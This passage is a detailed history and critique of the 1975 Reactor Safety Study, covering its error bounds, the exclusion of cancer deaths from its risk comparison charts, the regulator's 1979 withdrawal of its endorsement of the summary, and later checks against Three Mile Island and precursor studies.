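The Reactor Safety Study fitted nearly all of its data to log-normal distributions, and critics objected that some of the data did not look log-normal. Lewis and colleagues agreed that some fits were poor. In a few, every data point lay on the same side of the fitted curve. But they thought the poor fits would rarely cause an error of more than a factor of two or three, which was within the study's stated bounds.

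The Lewis review was harsher about adding a tenth of each release category's probability to its neighbors, which it called "plain wrong." This had only a small effect on the numbers, and it made the risk look higher. The reviewers suspected that there would have been an outcry if it had made the risk look lower.

Another complaint was that the study reported medians instead of means. The true probability is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is the average of all the possible values, weighted by likelihood, and it is higher than the median when a few possible values are very large. The group considered the use of medians mostly a labeling problem, since a reader who knows the shape and width of a distribution can calculate one from the other. Some readers had mistaken the medians for means and concluded that the study predicted fewer failures than it did.

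This complaint is minor only if the bounds are narrow. Suppose that the distribution is log-normal and that the error factor *k* marks its 95 percent point, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. Then

mean / median = exp[½ (ln *k* / 1.645)²]

The following table applies this to the study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, treated as a median.

| Error factor | Mean divided by median | Mean chance of a core melt per reactor-year | Average interval for 100 plants |
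|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1 in 12,000 | 120 years |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1 in 7,500 | 75 years |
| 30 | 8.5 | 1 in 2,400 | 24 years |
| 100 | 50 | 1 in 400 | 4 years |

The median is the same in every row, but estimating the chance of an accident next year requires the mean. If a plant's yearly chance of an accident is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in a million, the chance of an accident there next year is about one in 200. Using the geometric mean, one in 10,000, would make the plant look 50 times safer. So the group's finding that the bounds were too narrow also affects the estimate itself.

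The operating record rules out the bottom row, at least if military reactors are counted. With a factor of 100, the upper bound is one core melt in 200 reactor-years, so the 2,000 reactor-years up to 1975 should have included about ten. With a factor of 30, the upper bound is one in 670 reactor-years, almost exactly the limit the record sets. But the group questioned how far naval experience applied to commercial plants. The largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years by 1978, which sets a limit of one in 100 reactor-years and allows a factor of 200.

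That record helps only in estimating how likely a core melt is. The rarest accidents on the nuclear curve also depend on the containment, the weather and the evacuation, and no record puts a useful limit on the probability of the combination.

### Which rankings survive wider bounds

The charts' comparisons can hold even with an imprecise nuclear estimate if the gaps between the curves are large enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths can be used to check this. The gap for each hazard is how many times more likely it is than a reactor accident to kill that many people. A severe test multiplies the nuclear estimate by its error factor and divides the other hazard's frequency by 20, the allowance for a frequency based on a single recorded disaster. For the other hazard to remain more likely, the gap must exceed 100 if the nuclear error factor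 is 5, 600 if it is 30, and 2,000 if it is 100.

| Hazard | Gap at 1,000 deaths | Nuclear factor 5 | Nuclear factor 30 | Nuclear factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 40,000 | holds | holds | holds |
| Earthquake | 20,000 | holds | holds | holds |
| Explosion | 8,300 | holds | holds | holds |
| Fire | 5,000 | holds | holds | holds |
| Toxic gas | 1,000 | holds | holds | fails |
| Air crash | 500 | holds | fails | fails |
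| Meteorite | 1 | fails | fails | fails |

The severe test assumes two unlikely errors at once. If only the nuclear estimate is wrong, an error of a factor of 100 would change only the ranking for meteorites. The air crash figure for 1,000 deaths comes from a calculation about planes hitting crowds, so the factor of 20 may not cover its uncertainty. At 100 deaths, where the team had real crashes to count, the gap is a factor of 50,000, so the ranking is secure.

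If the team underestimated the number of deaths, the gaps would narrow too. The nuclear curve falls tenfold between 100 and 1,000 deaths, so if accidents killed four times as many people as the team calculated, the curve would rise by a factor of 4 in this range. Combining this with the factor of 5 for probability gives a factor of about 8 if the two errors are independent. Beyond 1,000 deaths the curve is steeper, and the same fourfold error would raise it by a factor of about 14.

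Even so, the claim that large fires and hurricanes were more likely than equally deadly reactor accidents could hold despite large errors in the estimates. The claim about meteors is less secure. With an error factor of 5, the chance of a reactor accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in 200,000 to one in five million a year. The meteor estimate of one in a million lies in the middle of that range, so the study's figures don't establish which was more likely.

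Yet many people remembered the meteor comparison. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Jim Lehrer summed up the study's main finding by saying that a serious nuclear accident was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city. Udall said the public had been told to relax because of that comparison, and that nuclear plants might be safer or less safe than that.

### Replies from the industry and the critics

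The Electric Power Research Institute published a comparison of the Lewis review with two reviews of its own. The institute agreed with the Lewis group on most issues, but not on the failure of reactors to shut down or on whether the Reactor Safety Study's results were too high or too low. It argued that the study could not have underestimated the risk by as much as a factor of 4, and that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high.

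By the same comparison, the study's error bars were 13 times too small. This supports the Lewis group's main finding and gives a number, which the group had declined to do. If the 13 multiplies the study's error factor of 5, the factor becomes 65. If it multiplies the ratio of the upper bound to the lower, the factor becomes about 18. But if the true risk could be at most four times the estimate, nearly all of the added uncertainty must be on the low side, where reactors are safer than the study claimed.

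By 1981 some of the study's defenders in the industry were arguing that its error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so. They were also comparing its predictions with the operating record of American reactors. That comparison can test the predicted failure rates of parts and systems, but it is much less informative about an accident that the study expected once in 100 million reactor-years.

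John Taylor, who ran Westinghouse's water reactor division, argued instead on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that the safety of nuclear plants came from design standards, inspections and several layers of backup systems, all of which predated the study. The industry had not relaxed any of them because of the study's low estimates. This is a fair argument that wider error bounds did not make any plant more dangerous, but it doesn't support the comparison charts, which need a numerical estimate of nuclear risk.

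The physicist Henry Kendall was a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had published a long critique of the study. He drew the opposite conclusion from the same finding, and said the uncertainties were so large that no one could rule out that reactors were "genuinely unsafe," though he added that they might not be. He thought calculating the risk was beyond the engineering science of the time.

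Von Hippel had similar doubts but stated them more narrowly. The group was divided over accidents that nobody had thought of. Some members argued that several hundred reactor-years of operation should have produced warning signs of any important ones, and that Browns Ferry was the only possible example. They concluded that unknown accidents might raise the study's estimate by a small factor at most. Von Hippel questioned whether anyone could know this about a machine as complex as a nuclear plant. EPRI found that the estimate could be too low by a factor of less than 4, while the limit set by operating experience allowed a factor of 30 or even 200.

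### Drawing a family of curves

Lewis and colleagues preferred to give only upper and lower bounds when data were too scarce for a reliable estimate, provided the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed a way to show such uncertainty on a frequency-consequence chart. They distinguished the frequency of an accident, or how often it would happen over a very long run, from the analyst's confidence in that frequency. A single curve shows only the frequency, so they recommended drawing several, each for a different level of confidence.

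For each number of deaths, the analyst works out a range of possible frequencies and marks, for example, its 5, 50 and 95 percent points. Joining the 95 percent points produces an upper curve, which the analyst is 95 percent sure lies above the true frequency. Joining the 50 percent points produces a middle curve, and joining the 5 percent points produces a lower one. The following table gives these points for the study's 100 reactors, using the study's own error factor of 5 and a wider one of 30.

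| Curve | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent, factor 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 95 percent, factor 5 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Median | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 5 percent, factor 5 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 5 percent, factor 30 | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30 million |

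On the study's logarithmic charts, an uncertainty factor of 5 in each direction would turn the nuclear line into a band about one and a half powers of ten high, and a factor of 30 into one almost three powers of ten high. The meteor curve would run through the band, while the curves for fires and hurricanes would stay well above it. Readers could then see which comparisons held despite the uncertainty, without having to apply the factors in the notes themselves.

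The table uses the same factor for every number of deaths, as the study did. A more realistic band would widen as the number of deaths rises, because estimates for the largest accidents depend on the most assumptions. The bands for hurricanes and fires would also widen where fewer events were recorded.

A family of curves is still only as accurate as the analyst's ranges. If Rasmussen's team had drawn one in 1975, they would presumably have used the factor of 5, and the outer curves would have been too close together. To answer the objection that no list of accidents is complete, Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding an entry for everything the analyst had not thought of. The dispute is then over how much probability to give that entry. Some of the Lewis group might have given it at most a few times the study's estimate, while von Hippel saw no way to rule out a much larger figure.

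## What the charts left out, and the regulator's withdrawal of its endorsement

The horizontal axes of the two charts of deaths are labeled only "Fatalities." For an air crash or a hurricane, this includes nearly everyone the event kills. For a reactor accident, it includes only people who die within about a year from a high dose of radiation, as a footnote on the preceding page explains. The charts omit later deaths from cancer, and a wider error band around the nuclear curve would not have included them.

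### Early deaths and cancer deaths in the summary's own figures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Executive Summary gives enough numbers to estimate the difference between early deaths and later cancers. It puts the chance of ten or more early deaths at one in three million per reactor-year, so an accident with a chance of one in a million would cause fewer than ten. For an accident with the same one-in-a-million chance, a later table lists 170 latent cancers a year, and a note says that most would occur "over a few decades." If that rate lasted 30 years, the total would be about 5,100. Over 20 years it would be 3,400, and over 40 years 6,800.

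The two figures may describe different accidents. Early deaths require a high dose, while latent cancers can also come from small doses spread over millions of people far downwind. The accident that ranks at one in a million for cancers may cause no early deaths, so dividing 5,000 by ten doesn't give the ratio of cancers to early deaths for any particular accident.

Averages avoid this problem because each kind of death can be averaged separately. For 100 plants, the chance of an accident with 5,000 or more cancer deaths is one in 10,000 a year. Such accidents add at least 0.5 deaths a year to the average, and smaller ones add more. The study's average for early deaths was 0.003 a year, so by its own figures early deaths made up less than 1 percent of the total.

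Counting cancer deaths would also have raised the nuclear curve. The yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths would have risen from one in a million to at least one in 10,000, since an accident that kills 5,000 people also counts as one that kills 1,000 or more. The following table shows how many times as likely as a nuclear accident each of the other hazards is to kill that many people.

| Hazard | Compared with reactors, early deaths only | Compared with reactors, cancer deaths included |
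|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 40,000 times as likely | at most 400 times |
| Earthquake | 20,000 times | at most 200 times |
| Explosion | 8,300 times | at most 83 times |
| Fire | 5,000 times | at most 50 times |
| Toxic gas | 1,000 times | at most 10 times |
| Air crash | 500 times | at most 5 times |
| Meteorite | equally likely | at most a hundredth as likely |

Hurricanes and earthquakes probably still pose a much greater risk than reactors, but the summary's factor of 10,000 and the match with meteors no longer hold. The change also weakens one of the study's two reasons for calling the nuclear risk comparatively small, that reactor accidents would be no larger than other accidents and often much smaller. The deadliest hurricane on the team's list killed 6,000 people. A reactor accident expected once in 10,000 years would kill nearly as many, and rarer ones would kill more.

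Even with the cancers counted, the average risk to one person looks low. Half a death a year among some 200 million Americans is a yearly risk of one in 400 million, about 12 times the summary's figure of one in five billion. Half a death is a minimum, so the true average would be higher, but it would have to be about 300 times higher to match the 160 deaths a year that the summary attributes to lightning. Leaving out the cancers therefore distorted the charts of large accidents more than it distorted the general conclusion about average risk.

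### How uncertain the cancer estimate was

The figure of 170 a year was uncertain. Most of the human data came from survivors of the atomic bombs and from uranium miners, and most of those people were still alive in the 1970s, so nobody knew how many would die of cancer. Many people downwind of a reactor would receive much lower doses than these groups had, often over many years, so the team had to estimate the effect of small doses from the effect of large ones.

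Lewis and colleagues identified two assumptions that affected the study's estimate of cancers. The first was that a given dose adds a fixed number of cancers to the existing rate. If the dose instead multiplies the existing rate, it produces more cancers, because that rate rises steeply with age. If every type of cancer followed this second pattern, the total would be about 1.5 times as high for a risk lasting 30 years and four times as high for a risk lasting a lifetime. The other assumption was that radiation received slowly does less harm, so the study reduced the effect of the lowest dose rates to a fifth. Most of the specialists the reviewers consulted favored some reduction but disagreed about how much.

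The review group, which had no biologist, did not choose between these views. It concluded that an upper limit of about five times the study's estimate, and certainly no more than ten times, would cover most of the disagreement among scientists. The study had set its upper limit at only three times the estimate and its lower limit at a sixth of it. For the one-in-a-million accident, the study's lower limit would be about 850 cancer deaths, five times the estimate would be about 25,000, and ten times would be about 50,000.

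The estimate had already changed greatly once, when the team revised the 1974 draft and corrected the rate at which weather removes radioactive cesium from the ground. Largely because of this correction, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported, the average number of latent cancers rose about sevenfold. The area needing decontamination grew fivefold, and the area people would have to leave grew tenfold. The team said these changes did not affect its basic conclusion that reactor risks were relatively small. They could not have affected the charts of deaths, which did not include cancers.

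### Testing the reason for counting only early deaths

The team counted only early deaths to keep the comparison consistent, because nobody had data on delayed deaths from other disasters. Some of those disasters may have caused many delayed deaths. Smoke and toxic gas can damage people's health for years, and famine and disease after the Banqiao Dam failure in China may have killed several times as many people as the flood itself. Adding delayed deaths to the nuclear curve alone would have made reactors look somewhat worse than they should compared with dams and fires.

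But the rule, though worded the same for every hazard, affected them very unequally. The study's own figures imply an average of more than 150 latent deaths for each early death from reactor accidents, so the rule left out over 99 percent of the deaths. A hurricane that killed 1,000 people at once would have to kill another 150,000 later to have the same ratio, and even a dam failure as bad as Banqiao has a far lower one. For those hazards, the rule left out only a small or moderate share of the deaths.

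The team compared the cancers instead with the number that would occur anyway. It expected 17,000 cancers a year from other causes among the ten million people whom a very large accident might expose, so 170 more would be an increase of 1 percent and hard to detect. This comparison is useful to an epidemiologist planning a survey, and residents can see from it that their individual risk would rise only slightly. But it is a poor way to compare disasters, because nearly any disaster looks small beside all the deaths in a country. About two million Americans died every year in the 1970s, so a hurricane that killed 1,000 people would have added 0.05 percent.

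A better argument for keeping early and latent deaths apart is that they differ in how many years of life are lost. Someone who dies of cancer at 70, decades after an accident, loses fewer years than a child who drowns in a flood. If each latent death took a third as many years as an early one, for example, 5,000 of them would equal about 1,700 early deaths by that measure. Lewis and colleagues agreed that nobody should just add the two together, but they thought it equally wrong to leave the latent deaths out. The study's team could have drawn a second nuclear line for cancers, or at least written "early fatalities" on the axis, without any data on hurricanes.

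### What reviewers told the team before publication

The team received about 1,800 pages of comments on the draft from some 90 organizations and individuals. The Environmental Protection Agency sent some of the most detailed, in December 1974 and August 1975. The agency and a contractor checked more than a dozen technical areas for errors that might change the results. They found many mistakes but only one that might raise the overall risk significantly, by as much as a factor of 2. That mistake was in the estimated chance that a boiling water reactor would fail to shut down, which the team agreed was too low.

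The agency's main reservation was about the presentation. In comments that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission printed with its replies, the agency objected to setting calculated risks beside recorded ones and to leaving latent deaths out of the comparison. It also pointed out that accidents were only part of the risk of nuclear power, which also came from normal operation, transport and storage of radioactive material, and sabotage. Above all, it thought the average reader would take the charts to mean that the nuclear risk was acceptable, even though the text said it left that judgment to others.

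The team thought these comments partly contradicted one another. It replied that most people have no experience of very rare disasters and need something to compare them with, and that it had never said the risk was acceptable. It called the handling of latent deaths "a troublesome matter" but kept the charts as they were. It accepted the agency's suggestion to show uncertainties with the comparisons, and these became the error factors in the notes. The team's reply about acceptability covered only what it had written, and did not address the agency's concern about what readers would conclude.

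A study group of the American Physical Society, also chaired by Harold Lewis, published comments on the draft in the summer of 1975. The group thought event trees and fault trees could show which parts of a reactor were relatively strong or weak. But because of its experience with very low probabilities, it had no confidence in the draft's absolute probabilities.

In reply, the team explained where the low probabilities came from. It described most of the important accidents as a product of five terms:

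frequency = *P*(initiating event) × *P*(safety systems fail) × *P*(containment fails) × *P*(weather) × *P*(population)

The first, fourth and fifth terms came from experience and measurements. Fault trees supplied only the second, usually about one in 100, and the third was about one in ten. The engineering analysis therefore had to justify a factor of about one in 1,000 rather than one in a billion, which is a good answer to the suspicion that fault trees had produced absurdly small numbers. But this applies only to most of the accidents. The team's estimate for the three control rods was one in a billion, and it came from a single engineering calculation. The answer also depends on the five terms being independent, or on the analysts having found every link between them.

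Some official reviewers agreed with the study's conclusion. AEC (1974), a review of the draft by the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff, found the nuclear risk very low and smaller than most other risks people face. The staff thought the comparison was useful for readers who had no feel for small probabilities. They even thought the study had substantially overstated the likelihood of core melts. These reviewers belonged to the agency that had sponsored the study, but they knew reactors well and did not approve everything.

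The AEC staff thought the draft was too optimistic about some consequences of an accident, and the later sevenfold increase in estimated cancers supported this view. They wanted the study to explain more fully how its results would change under other assumptions about health. They also noted that an average risk hides large differences between people, since someone living beside a reactor or below a dam faces far more danger than someone living elsewhere. They described the comparison of risks to society as one contribution, open to different interpretations, rather than the final judgment.

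### How the regulator publicized the comparisons

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was much less reserved when it announced the final report on 30 October 1975. In its press release, quoted in Hendrie (1979), the commission called the study a realistic assessment, repeated the factors of 10,000 and 1,000 from the charts, and put the chance that someone living near a plant would be "fatally injured" in a reactor accident at one in five billion. The commission's chairman called the report soundly based and impressive, and said its message was that the risk from reactors was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks.

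The press release also changed the claim slightly. The Executive Summary had compared accidents that kill large numbers of people, but the press release described nuclear plants as 10,000 times less likely than other human activities "to produce fatal accidents." The charts don't cover accidents that kill one or two people, because their horizontal axes start at ten deaths. The new claim probably understated the difference, since ordinary accidents killed more than 100,000 Americans a year, but the study had not calculated the difference for all fatal accidents.

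The press release gave the early risk as a chance of dying but described latent cancers only as a small percentage of normal rates that would be difficult to detect. The passages Hendrie quoted include neither the figure of 170 a year nor a total for several decades.

In August 1972 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the Reactor Safety Study would provide a basis for recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, the law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Congress therefore had a practical reason to care whether the study's summary described the results fairly.

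### From the House hearings to the review

Morris Udall held hearings on the study in June 1976. His subcommittee's staff issued a critical report, *Observations on the Reactor Safety Study*, in January 1977, and in March he sent it to the commission with his request for a new summary. In the letters that followed, which Lewis and colleagues reprinted, Udall and the commission disagreed about what needed fixing.

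The commission argued that the summary expressed the views of the people who had done the study, and that a new summary written by other people would not change that. It preferred to treat the whole study as a completed step in the development of risk assessment. Udall replied in June that the summary gave a misleading impression of how certain and comprehensive the conclusions were. He didn't insist on a new summary but wanted a clear statement of what the study did and did not establish about reactor safety.

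Lewis sided with the commission on this point. He told Udall that he considered the summary defective, but that rewriting it would be "a futile gesture" and a review of the whole study would do more good. As a result, everyone who already had the summary kept the original charts, and the review group did not report until September 1978, three years after publication.

### The review group on the summary

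Lewis and colleagues concluded that the study's executive summary was written for the public, in "a generally soothing tone," rather than to give officials the main findings. They found it a poor description of the report, and thought it failed to show the full consequences of an accident or to emphasize how uncertain the probabilities were. Lewis later told the commissioners that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other dangers, and should not have been part of the report.

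The group also questioned whether the hazards were comparable. Cars, air travel, electricity and hurricanes carry different risks. The first three also bring different benefits, while hurricanes bring none. People who accept the danger of driving have not agreed to accept an equal danger from something else. The group still thought the regulator could properly have published a comparison as a separate document, but conceded that even this was debatable.

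The study had said it made no judgment on whether the nuclear risk was acceptable, but according to the review, the summary and two chapters of the main report presented their conclusions in a way that suggested it was. The reviewers insisted on separating an engineer's estimate of how often an accident will happen and how many people it will kill from the question of whether people accept that risk. Answering that question means studying how people behave or what they think, and the decision about nuclear power also involves its cost, its effects on the environment and the spread of nuclear weapons.

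The reviewers quoted a passage from the economist John Maynard Keynes to show that the probability of a danger doesn't settle how people should feel about it. The French naturalist Buffon had proposed ignoring any chance below one in 10,000, because a man of 56 has roughly that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. The historian Edward Gibbon replied by imagining a lottery to choose someone for immediate death, and asked whether a person whose name was on one of the 10,000 tickets would be perfectly easy. The two cases differ partly because a man who knows he is healthy has a lower chance of dying than the average. But someone also organizes the lottery, and people may reasonably object to a danger that someone else has decided to impose on them.

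Rasmussen's team had been the first to systematically calculate the delayed cancers, thyroid damage, genetic defects and contaminated land that might follow a reactor accident, and the group gave the study credit for this. The reviewers thought the work had made clear how much such effects mattered for the design and location of plants. But the team had not displayed the figures prominently among its findings, and the summary obscured the work.

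### Requests the team did not act on

Reviewers had often suggested labeling the deaths in the summary's charts "early fatalities." Lewis and colleagues called the lack of response "egregious." A technical reason for it is hard to find, since the change would have added one word to each chart and the study team used the term elsewhere in the report.

Several reviewers had also asked the team to correct where the charts marked each curve's change from experience to extrapolation, but the team did not. Correct marks would have shown readers that the record of air crashes stopped at about 200 deaths, that the dam curve was based on a single disaster above about 450 deaths, and that no part of the nuclear curve was based on recorded accidents.

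The team's replies on technical matters were also sometimes wrong. Critics had warned that a molten core might contaminate groundwater. The team answered that even if the water reached a fairly small river, flowing at 13,000 cubic feet per second, radioactive strontium would stay well below the legal limit for drinking water. The review group checked this using the study's own figure of more than 100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) entering the river each day. That river carries about 32 billion liters a day, so each liter would contain about three billionths of a curie, 10 times the limit of 0.3 billionths.

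One reviewer told the group that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them remained in the final version. The group did not endorse this count, but it concluded that the team had responded to valid criticism less well than it should have, and that part of the regulator's staff had developed something close to a "siege mentality."

It also blamed the critics. In the dispute over reactors, a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything." Serious objections were hard to find among the rest. Much of the country's expertise was in the nuclear industry, where people had reasons to be careful about what they said. Because the summary had raised the question of acceptability, many reviewers focused on that instead of checking the calculations.

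The report was also very hard to check. It was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Members of the group described following references from the main report to one appendix and then another without finding how the team had done a particular calculation. Most thorough reviews appeared only after the final version, because the time between the draft and the final report was too short.

The Union of Concerned Scientists made a more serious accusation. Its executive director, Daniel Ford, told the review group that the team had deliberately avoided collecting damaging information, and he asked for an investigation. The organization's long critique of August 1977 cited two internal memos about quality control in reactor construction. According to the memos, the team could either look only for evidence that quality control was adequate or examine the defects that inspectors had actually found.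 The memos' writer preferred the second approach but listed as a disadvantage that inspection records contain mostly bad news.

The review group concluded that the study had, overall, been a conscientious and honest effort. Frank von Hippel dissociated himself from the section of its report on this accusation. The memos show that someone on the team considered how the results would look, which is a fair reason for concern, but the stated preference for examining real defects is evidence against simple concealment.

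### What the commission withdrew in January 1979

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a policy statement, which its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent to Udall and the heads of two other congressional panels. According to Hendrie, the commission accepted the review group's main findings and withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary. It agreed that the review of the draft had been inadequate and said it did not regard the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable.

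That last sentence went further than the review itself in one respect. Lewis and his colleagues had found the error bounds too narrow and had warned against using the absolute figures uncritically, but the commission declined to rely on the total at all. Because the nuclear curve plotted that total, the comparisons with hurricanes and meteors lost the regulator's support along with the summary.

The commission kept the study's method and told its staff to use parts of the study wherever the data were good enough. It did not withdraw the study or conclude that reactors were more dangerous than the study had estimated. As the review group had advised, it also supported wider use in regulation of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for calculations of this kind.

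The instructions to staff were more specific.

- **Distribution.** The staff had to send the review and the policy statement to everyone known to have received the study. From then on, it could distribute the study or its summary only with both documents attached.
- **Comparisons with other risks.** The staff could still use the study's curves and tables, but only with an indication of their wide uncertainty. It also had to mention the difficulty of trusting estimates far below the limits set by experience.
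- **Regulation.** The study's probabilities could help in comparing one design with another, but they could not be the main basis for a decision. The model of deaths and damage could not be the basis for licensing a particular site until others had refined and tested it.
- **Past decisions.** The staff had to find out how far earlier licenses and official statements had relied on the study, so that the commission could decide whether to change them.

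The warning about experience, which had become a condition for every official comparison, closely resembles the doubt that only one of the review's seven members, von Hippel, had recorded in a footnote.

The instruction on comparisons did not mention latent deaths. The commission had accepted the finding that the summary failed to show the full consequences of an accident, but an official could follow the instruction exactly by adding a wide error band to the old chart and leaving the axis labeled "Fatalities". Attaching the review helped readers willing to study it, but not people who had seen the charts in a newspaper or a speech.

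### Risk comparisons after the withdrawal

Some later comparisons were more useful because they weighed nuclear power against other sources of electricity. NRC (1980), a letter to Commissioner Victor Gilinsky, discussed several studies summarized by fellows of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the regulator's panel of outside experts. Each study found that nuclear plants posed a smaller risk to public health and safety than existing coal and oil plants producing the same amount of electricity.

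This meets one of the review group's objections, though it doesn't make the nuclear estimate more certain. Unlike reactors and hurricanes, coal, oil and nuclear plants all provide the same benefit, and a country that builds fewer of one will probably need more of another. The group had itself recommended risk assessments of other ways to generate electricity. The letter also asked for equal treatment of future improvements, so that a comparison would not match future reactors with existing coal plants.

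In February 1981 the regulator published the kind of separate document the review group had suggested. *A Risk Comparison* (Coppola and Hall, 1981) compared the risks to society from natural and man-made hazards. Coppola and Hall worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had also produced WASH-740 in 1957. Publishing the comparison on its own meant readers would no longer mistake it for a summary of the Reactor Safety Study.

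Separate publication solved only part of the problem. Coppola and Hall compared only deaths, again leaving out injuries, contaminated land and the loss of people's homes. They took their data and analysis from existing literature. Such a survey can show a wide range where published estimates disagree, which is an improvement on a single line. But its nuclear estimates are no more reliable than the studies they come from, and in 1981 those studies were still based on very few reactor accidents.

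## Reactor accidents and later risk studies as a check on the nuclear curve

Operating experience can check the first step of the nuclear calculation, the frequency of core melts. Rasmussen's team put the chance at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. By 2026 American commercial reactors had run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts in that time is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.25), or 22 percent. One has happened, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

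The record alone suggests a rate of one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate of one in 20,000. Applying the study's uncertainty factors for a single event gives a range for the true rate of one in 1,100 to one in 97,000. The study's estimate falls within this range, but so would one 18 times higher.

The result also depends on when the count stops. At the time of the accident, American plants had run for only about 400 reactor-years, and the study's rate gives a 2 percent chance of a core melt in that time. But a count that stops on the day of an accident exaggerates the danger. A count up to the present probably understates the danger from the plants of 1975, because the accident led to better equipment and training.

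### Three Mile Island

The accident began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Closed valves blocked the water from the backup pumps. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

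A stuck valve drains a reactor much as a small broken pipe does. Most safety work before 1975, according to Bartel, had concentrated on large breaks, and Rasmussen's team was right that small ones mattered more. But the team had not identified a sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed. It had also studied a Westinghouse reactor at Surry, whereas the one at Three Mile Island was a Babcock & Wilcox design with different steam generators.

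*Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990) contains a review by nine experts, including Rasmussen, for the regulator's commissioners. The experts noted that, according to the president's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, it was of the type the Reactor Safety Study had found most probable, and they considered it in effect a confirmation of the study. That is fair for the ranking of accidents, but one accident of this type is only modest evidence, because the smallest pipe breaks accounted for a third of the core melts calculated for Surry.

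Minogue (1983), the regulator's research director, drew a narrower conclusion in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*. He thought that risk analysis could readily predict which functions and systems failed, but did not model well the operators' mistaken decision to intervene. Robert Bernero, who ran the regulator's risk analysis division, said in 1983 that the nuclear community "got hung up on the safety-goal application" of risk analysis and neglected its use in managing risks (quoted in Lochbaum, 2000, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*).

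The accident also tested the study's estimate of how much radioactivity a melting core releases. The team had assumed that every core melt would breach the containment, usually through the floor, although Bartel credits the study with predicting that the containment would hold. At Three Mile Island the melted fuel never left the reactor vessel, and nobody off-site received a significant dose. Within a year, several scientists had told the regulator that far less radioactivity had escaped than the study's methods implied. The regulator then began a long reassessment of releases.

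### Estimating core damage from near misses

One core melt is very little data, so analysts also counted failures that might have led to one. The Lewis group had recommended this in 1978. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, searched about 19,400 reports of equipment failures and other events at American plants from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail and identified 169 as precursors, events that could be part of a chain leading to severe core damage.

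For each precursor they drew an event tree and estimated the chance that core damage would follow. If a plant lost its outside power, for example, they estimated how likely its remaining safety systems were to fail too. If a safety system was broken, they estimated how likely the plant was to need it before anyone repaired it. Ten events that each had a one in 100 chance of core damage count as roughly a tenth of an accident. Fifty-two precursors had at least a one in 1,000 chance of core damage.

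The result was between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the study's rate for core melts. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate. The Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California also made large contributions. At Rancho Seco, a dropped light bulb caused a short circuit that cut power to many of the instruments.

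William Cottrell, whose center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory carried out the work, asked in a preface whether anyone could say that such an accident should have been expected every 4 years or every 100. A simple calculation suggested that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of 10 or even 100.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reviewed the precursors in 1982 and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. Dividing it by 30 gives one case in 6,700 to 18,000 reactor-years, close to the study's figure. But as Minogue explained, the institute had included reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from the later years, which artificially lowers the rate. It had also allowed for the expected benefit of repairs and new rules since Three Mile Island, which is reasonable in a forecast but can't show how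 dangerous plants were in the 1970s. The institute argued more convincingly that the event trees didn't match the equipment at real plants and gave operators too little credit for improvising.

| Estimate for American plants | Core melt or severe core damage per reactor-year | Compared with the 1975 study |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 | |
| Precursors, 1969–1979 | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 | 34 to 90 times |
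| The same, revised after review | 1 in 770 to 1 in 290 | 26 to 70 times |
| Industry's recalculation | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 6,700 | 1 to 3 times |
| Average of published plant risk studies, 1983 | about 1 in 3,300 | 6 times |
| Precursors, 1980–1981, preliminary | about 1 in 4,000 | 5 times |

Minogue thought the precursor results and the plant risk studies were "not inconsistent" once Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco were left out, on the assumption that the industry had fixed their causes. The industry may have fixed those three causes, but the next serious event will probably have a different one. An analyst who leaves out every serious event after the industry has responded to it will always get a low rate.

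The fall in 1980 and 1981 is encouraging, but it is based on only eight events with a chance of core damage above one in 1,000. *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's report on those two years, also concluded that the average rate had fallen, but could not show that every decrease was statistically significant.

The individual failure rates were much closer to the 1975 study's than the total was. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of their rates for initiating events and safety functions were within a factor of 10 of the study's. Minogue attributed much of the remaining difference to failures with a shared cause and to subtle interactions between systems, which risk analysts could not yet model.

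### Worldwide estimates after Fukushima

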